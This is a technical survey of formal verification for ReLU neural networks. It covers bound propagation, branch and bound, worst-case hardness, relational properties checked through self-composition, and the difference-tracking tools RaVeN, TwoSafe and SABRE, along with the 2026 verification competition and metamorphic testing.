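Suppose the rule is that the output never exceeds 2.2. The first sum lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1, so the two ReLUs return values between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges gives 0 to 3, which is too wide to prove the rule. The output can't reach 3, because the first unit reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and the second reaches 1 only if x₂ is 0, but the ranges don't record how each unit depends on x₂.

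A better method stores each value as a formula in the inputs. The first sum is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing and the unit's value is exactly x₁ + x₂. Such a unit is called stable. The second unit is unstable because its sum, z, can have either sign. Between −1 and 1, however, the ReLU's graph lies between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 0.5. Putting this strip in place of the ReLU gives an output of 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus an unknown amount between 0 and 0.5, so at most 2.5. Many tools describe such sets as zonotopes, which consist of a centre plus multiples of some fixed directions, with each multiple between −1 and 1. (Athavale and colleagues put a wider strip around the ReLU in their own calculation and again get 0 to 3.)

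Since 2.5 is still above 2.2, the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU returns its input unchanged and f = 2x₁. Otherwise the second ReLU returns 0 and f = x₁ + x₂. Neither formula can exceed 2, so the rule holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. As Fukuda and colleagues describe it, the verifier first computes bounds. If the bounds don't prove the rule, the verifier uses them to find an input that might break it and runs the network on that input. If the input does break the rule, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, treats its two sides as separate problems and repeats the process on each.

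Splitting some ReLUs tightens the final bound far more than splitting others. Trying every split would take too long, so a common method, BaBSR, estimates the effect of each one from values that the bound calculation has already produced.

### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The easier half of this result is that a violation has a short proof, which lists the side of its bend each ReLU is on. With those sides fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether any input consistent with them breaks the rule.

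The other half shows that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0, so it computes "a or b or c". With 1 − a for "not a", a network can evaluate a whole list of such clauses and count how many hold. Further units can subtract a large enough penalty whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The rule "the output is always less than the number of clauses" is then false exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Nobody knows a fast method for all puzzles of this kind, and a fast and complete verifier would be one.

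Verifying a network trained for practical use can be much easier than the worst case, because the network wasn't constructed to encode a hard problem. The worst-case hardness result explains why every complete verifier runs out of time on some inputs, but it doesn't predict which ones.

### Two copies side by side

Tools that check single executions can also check a rule about pairs if engineers place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network, called a product network. It takes x and x′ as input and returns f(x) and f(x′). The relation between the inputs becomes an ordinary precondition, and the relation between the outputs becomes an ordinary postcondition. This technique is called self-composition. With k copies, it turns any k-safety property in the general form into a property of single executions of the product network.

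The rule is still relational for the original network, because the product network is a new classifier with its own inputs. A correction layer on the product network would need both inputs and both outputs, but a layer on the original network has access to only one of each.

Self-composition doesn't change the worst-case complexity class. Using k copies of the network multiplies the number of ReLUs by k, and a violation still has a short proof if the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear comparisons. Relational properties are also no easier to verify in general. Suppose the puzzle network above is modified to subtract one less than the number of clauses from its output and then apply one more ReLU. The modified network returns 0 everywhere if the puzzle has no solution, and 1 at any solution. Deciding whether it gives the same output for every two inputs therefore decides whether the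 puzzle has a solution.

Problems in the same complexity class can still have very different running times. Adding a second copy of an ACAS Xu network squares the maximum number of cases, from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰.

A property of several executions also tends to cover a larger region of inputs than a property of one. In a small ball around one photograph, most ReLUs stay on one side of their bend, so the verifier doesn't need to split them into cases. Over a wide region, many more are unstable, meaning they can fall on either side. Fukuda and colleagues measured a similar effect by changing how many of the inputs could vary. In two copies of a network, with 2,068 ReLUs in total, an average of 17 were unstable when an eighth of the inputs could vary, 83 when half could, and 406 when all could.

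A third difficulty is that ordinary bounds on a product network discard the connection between the copies. The small network above shows how much precision this can lose.

### Bounding a difference

Suppose two outputs must differ by at most 0.25 whenever their inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The largest possible output difference for such inputs is 0.2. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) raises the output from 1 to 1.2.

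If a verifier bounds each copy's output separately by 0 to 3, it can only conclude that the two outputs differ by at most 3. Splitting each copy until its range is exact reduces this bound only to 2. More work on the separate ranges can't reduce it further, because the network returns 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), and the ranges don't record that these two inputs are far apart.

The alternative is to track the difference between the copies through the network. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The copies' first sums then differ by d₁ + d₂ and their second sums by d₁ − d₂, so each pair of sums differs by at most 0.2. A ReLU never increases the size of a difference, so each of the two units adds at most 0.2 to the difference between the outputs, which gives a bound of 0.4.

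Formulas improve the bound again. The first unit is stable in both copies, so its outputs differ by exactly d₁ + d₂. For the second, Fukuda and colleagues describe a rule from RaVeN, a verifier that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024. If the sums in the two copies differ by d, and d lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ difference after the ReLU ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l)

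Here l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the upper limit is d/2 + 0.1, where d = d₁ − d₂. Adding the first unit's difference gives 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.1, which is at most 0.3.

The proof finishes with two cases, depending on the sign of d. If d is positive or zero, the difference after the ReLU is at most d, so the total is at most 2d₁, or 0.2. If d is negative, the difference after the ReLU is at most 0, so the total is at most d₁ + d₂, which is also 0.2. Exchanging the two inputs gives the same limit on the size of a negative total.

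| Method | Largest output difference it allows |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges of 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Exact separate ranges | 2 |
| Ranges for the differences | 0.4 |
| Formulas for the differences | 0.3 |
| Formulas, after one split on the sign of a difference | 0.2 |
| True maximum | 0.2 |

### From altered networks to altered inputs

Researchers first tracked differences in this way to compare two versions of a network on the same input. Tools such as ReluDiff (2020) compute how much the output of a compressed or rounded network can differ from the original's. Athavale and colleagues give an extreme case in which both versions are the small network above, so their outputs on the same input are equal. Using a separate zonotope for each copy gives a bound of 1 on the difference, because each copy has its own unknown amount at the unstable ReLU. Tracking the difference gives a bound of 0, because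 the difference starts at 0 and stays there.

RaVeN applied the idea to one network run on two or more inputs. It computes bounds for each execution and for the differences between executions, and uses the bounds on each execution to tighten the bounds on the differences. For instance, if a unit's sum is negative in both executions, both ReLUs return 0, so the difference between their outputs is 0 however far apart the sums are.

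Universal perturbations need another kind of link. In the rule for two photographs, the runs share a pattern, and the verifier has to show that at least one answer is right. RACoon, the method in Banerjee and Singh's paper, does this by combining the bounds of several runs. Suppose the pattern has one adjustable strength p between −1 and 1, and the right label leads by at least 1 + 2p on the first photograph and at least 1 − 2p on the second. Either lower limit can be negative, so neither proves that its photograph is safe. The two limits add up to 2 for every p, however, so at least one lead is always positive. RACoon searches for the weights on the bounds and the strips around the ReLUs that make the combined bound as strong as possible.

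RABBit, also from 2024, added branch and bound for the same type of property, splitting on the ReLUs of individual runs. In 2026, two groups worked on the harder case in which both inputs can vary over a region.

### TwoSafe

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues published TwoSafe, which verifies both confidence-based forms of global robustness. Their 2024 method used self-composition and a general verifier, and scaled to networks with at most 15 ReLUs.

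TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network in step, one for each copy and one for the difference. The difficulty was to describe the pairs of inputs at the start. For one input between 0 and 1 and a permitted difference of 0.1, the solution is

- x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b
- x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b′

where a, b and b′ each range from −1 to 1. The shared number a places the pair, and b and b′ move each input by up to 0.05 from that place. These formulas cover every permitted pair and no others.

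Simpler descriptions of the two inputs do not cover the right pairs. Using the same numbers for both inputs makes them equal, so the verifier would miss every pair whose inputs differ. Using separate numbers lets the inputs differ by as much as 1. Defining x′ as x plus or minus up to 0.1 lets x′ range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report violations outside the permitted inputs.

Splitting needs similar care, because a verifier that cut the range of both inputs at 0.5 and checked the halves separately would never check the pair 0.48 and 0.52. TwoSafe instead splits the range of a, so that one part covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the other covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. Every permitted pair then lies wholly within at least one part.

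At the output, TwoSafe checks for every pair of different classes whether x could get the first class and x′ the second with enough confidence. Confidence involves exponentials, so the program uses a linear condition that every sufficiently confident answer meets. For a confidence above τ, the top score must lead every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), about 2.2 for 90 per cent. Some answers that are not confident enough may also meet this condition, which can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

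The next table shows selected results, with a two-hour limit per problem. The asymmetric property forbids any change of class from a confident answer, while the symmetric property forbids only a change to a different class that is also predicted confidently. "Change" is the permitted difference in each scaled input.

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | Change | Confidence | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
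| Bar exam results | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.5 s | Proved in 2 s |
| Particle types | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.8 | No answer | Proved in 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | No answer | Proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved in 182 s | Proved in 146 s |
| Human activities | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 s | Proved in 11 s |
| Human activities | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.6 | No answer | Violated, found in 11 s |
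| Human activities | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | No answer | Proved in 11 s |

The earlier method solved only the first of these problems. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported violations that did not exist. One cause was its rougher approximation of confidence, which had an error of up to 0.40 for five classes.

The violation in the second-to-last problem also shows that the asymmetric version of the property is false, although TwoSafe ran out of memory on that version. Two nearby inputs that get different classes with high confidence violate both versions.

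Going from 15 to 500 ReLUs is a large advance, but the number of ReLUs is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. TwoSafe needed over 168,000 splits for the hardest ACAS Xu proof and none for any of the activity proofs, although the activity network has more ReLUs and over a hundred times as many inputs. The activity network has fewer layers in which errors can build up, and its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which other researchers had found makes verification easier. Networks whose developers did not plan for verification may be much harder to verify.

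The ACAS Xu result is also limited to encounters with a distant and much slower intruder, the same region as the first of the ten customary rules. A change of 0.001 in the scaled distance is about 60 feet. TwoSafe also searches for inputs on which the classifier is as confident as the property requires, and it found some for every network except ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu proofs may therefore hold only because no input in that region reaches the required confidence.

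### SABRE

In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues published SABRE, which adds branch and bound to RaVeN's bounds. It splits on whether a unit's sum is larger in the first copy or the second, as in the last step of the worked example. Earlier methods split on whether a sum is positive or negative within one copy. To choose which unit to split, SABRE adapts BaBSR's estimate to differences between the two copies.

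The property is global robustness in its score form, applied to one chosen score. Fukuda and colleagues compared SABRE with RaVeN, which doesn't split, and with a variant that uses similar bounds but splits on ReLUs in single copies. Both splitting methods start with RaVeN, so the last two columns count only the problems that RaVeN had left open:

| Network | Units | Problems | RaVeN | Added by splits in single copies | Added by SABRE |
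|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 9 | 67 |
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | 98 | 204 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39 per cent, within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. Much of the gain came from choosing the right unit. A version of SABRE that picked units at random added only 116 solved problems.

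Splitting within single copies of the network did better on the CIFAR-10 photographs, partly because of the size of the permitted difference between images. When two images could differ by 1/256 of the brightness range in each colour value, SABRE solved 5 additional problems and the rival method solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the rival 4. When the inputs are almost equal, the differences inside the network are already small, so splitting on their signs removes little uncertainty. Fukuda and colleagues also found many more unstable ReLUs in this network than in the others.

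SABRE is incomplete even with unlimited time. Suppose it has established that a unit's sum is 0.3 larger in the first copy. The difference after the ReLU can still be anything from 0 to 0.3, depending on where the two sums lie relative to zero. Splits in single copies would remove this uncertainty, because enough of them make every ReLU linear. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split but have no rule yet for when to switch.

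The unit counts in this table are not directly comparable with the ReLU counts in TwoSafe's table, because the proofs cover different input regions. For the image networks, both inputs had to lie in a small box around one picture, with the maximum change to each colour value set between 2/256 and 12/256. These problems are relational but local in scope, despite the name "global robustness". TwoSafe's activity proofs cover the full range of all 561 inputs. So far, researchers have obtained proofs about pairs of inputs either for networks with thousands of units or for the whole input space, but not both.

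General-purpose tools are also beginning to cover relational rules. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can now certify two kinds of fairness: that a prediction doesn't change with a sensitive attribute, and that similar people get similar outcomes. The verifier reports the share of inputs for which it has proved fairness. The remaining inputs may violate the fairness rule or may be undecided.

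### The 2026 competition

The annual competition gives a sense of which problems developers attempt with single-execution verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 3,618 scored problems for 2026. ACAS Xu, with 13,000 weights per network, is now among the small cases. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights, and some of its problems allow changes to all 150,528 input values. A problem's inclusion shows where developers expect progress, not that any tool can solve it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

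Most of the problems concern single executions, such as the robustness of one image's label or a permitted output range for a given input range. Relational rules are less common. One long-standing set of problems covers networks that database and video-streaming software uses to make predictions, and some of its rules require the larger of two inputs to get the larger output. The old file format could express such a rule only if the network file itself contained two copies of the network.

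That format, VNN-LIB 1.0, also made relational rules harder to write because it couldn't express linear conditions that connect several variables, such as "x and x′ differ by at most 0.1". Developers sometimes built the missing condition into the network instead. For an aircraft taxiing controller, for example, the permitted output depends on the input, so they added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, where the format could refer to them.

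The 2026 version, VNN-LIB 2.0, removes these limits and also allows several networks and non-linear operations, which is enough to express the relational rules in Francobaldi and colleagues' template. Recourse is still awkward to express when an applicant has infinitely many alternatives, because a specification in the competition describes a counterexample as a finite list of values.

VNN-LIB 2.0 already has relational uses. Four sets of problems exist only in this format, and two of them use ACAS Xu networks. Judging by their names, one of these two sets tests monotonicity, and the other, "isomorphic", seems to compare networks with the same structure. Each has 50 problems with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Together they make up less than 3 per cent of the competition and belong to its extended track, which holds the problems that fewer than half of the participants voted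 for. The developers of PyRAT, which came third overall, report that zonotopes for relations between runs enabled it to handle the new properties.

The competition also tightened its rules on counterexamples. The reported inputs must now satisfy the precondition exactly, so two inputs 0.1000001 apart don't refute a rule about inputs within 0.1. The organisers run the network themselves to obtain the outputs. If the outputs break the rule only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool that reports a proof. For a relational rule, both outputs have rounding errors, so borderline cases may be more common.

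### Testing without correct labels

Engineers can still test a network that is too large for any verifier. An accuracy test requires someone to supply the right answer for every input, but a test of a relational rule does not. For example, engineers can test the rule "a lower income must not turn a refusal into an acceptance" by comparing the model's decisions on two applications, without knowing whether either applicant deserves the loan.

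Christakis and colleagues used this advantage in their 2022 study. They designed a small language in which an engineer specifies how to obtain the related inputs, what conditions they must meet and how the outputs must compare. A program turns the specification into tests, runs the model on each group of inputs and reports the groups that violate it. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The approach treats the model as a black box, so the same language worked for tables of personal data, images, hotel reviews and the spacecraft game, where no verifier discussed here would apply.

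Many of the models, including the COMPAS network, had violations, and developers can use such cases to train better models. But a violation doesn't show which of the answers is wrong, so anyone correcting the training data still has to decide.

A test that finds no violation is much weaker evidence than one that does. The toy classifier switches from "turn" to "go on" at 2 km. If a tester picks a random distance between 0 and 3.9 km and compares the output there with the output 100 metres further on, the pair has about a 2.6 per cent chance of straddling the switch. A hundred such tests have about a 7 per cent chance of missing it. If the two distances are only 1 metre apart, the tester needs about 10,000 tests for the same chance of finding the switch. In general, if n random tests all pass, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/n of the pairs drawn in this way break the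 rule, but one cannot conclude that none do.

Directed searches find violations faster than random ones. Many competition tools first follow the network's gradients towards inputs that might violate the property, and try to prove the property only if this search fails. SobolBox, another entry, uses sampling and optimisation throughout, and can report that a property holds when the outputs it has found do not violate it. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".
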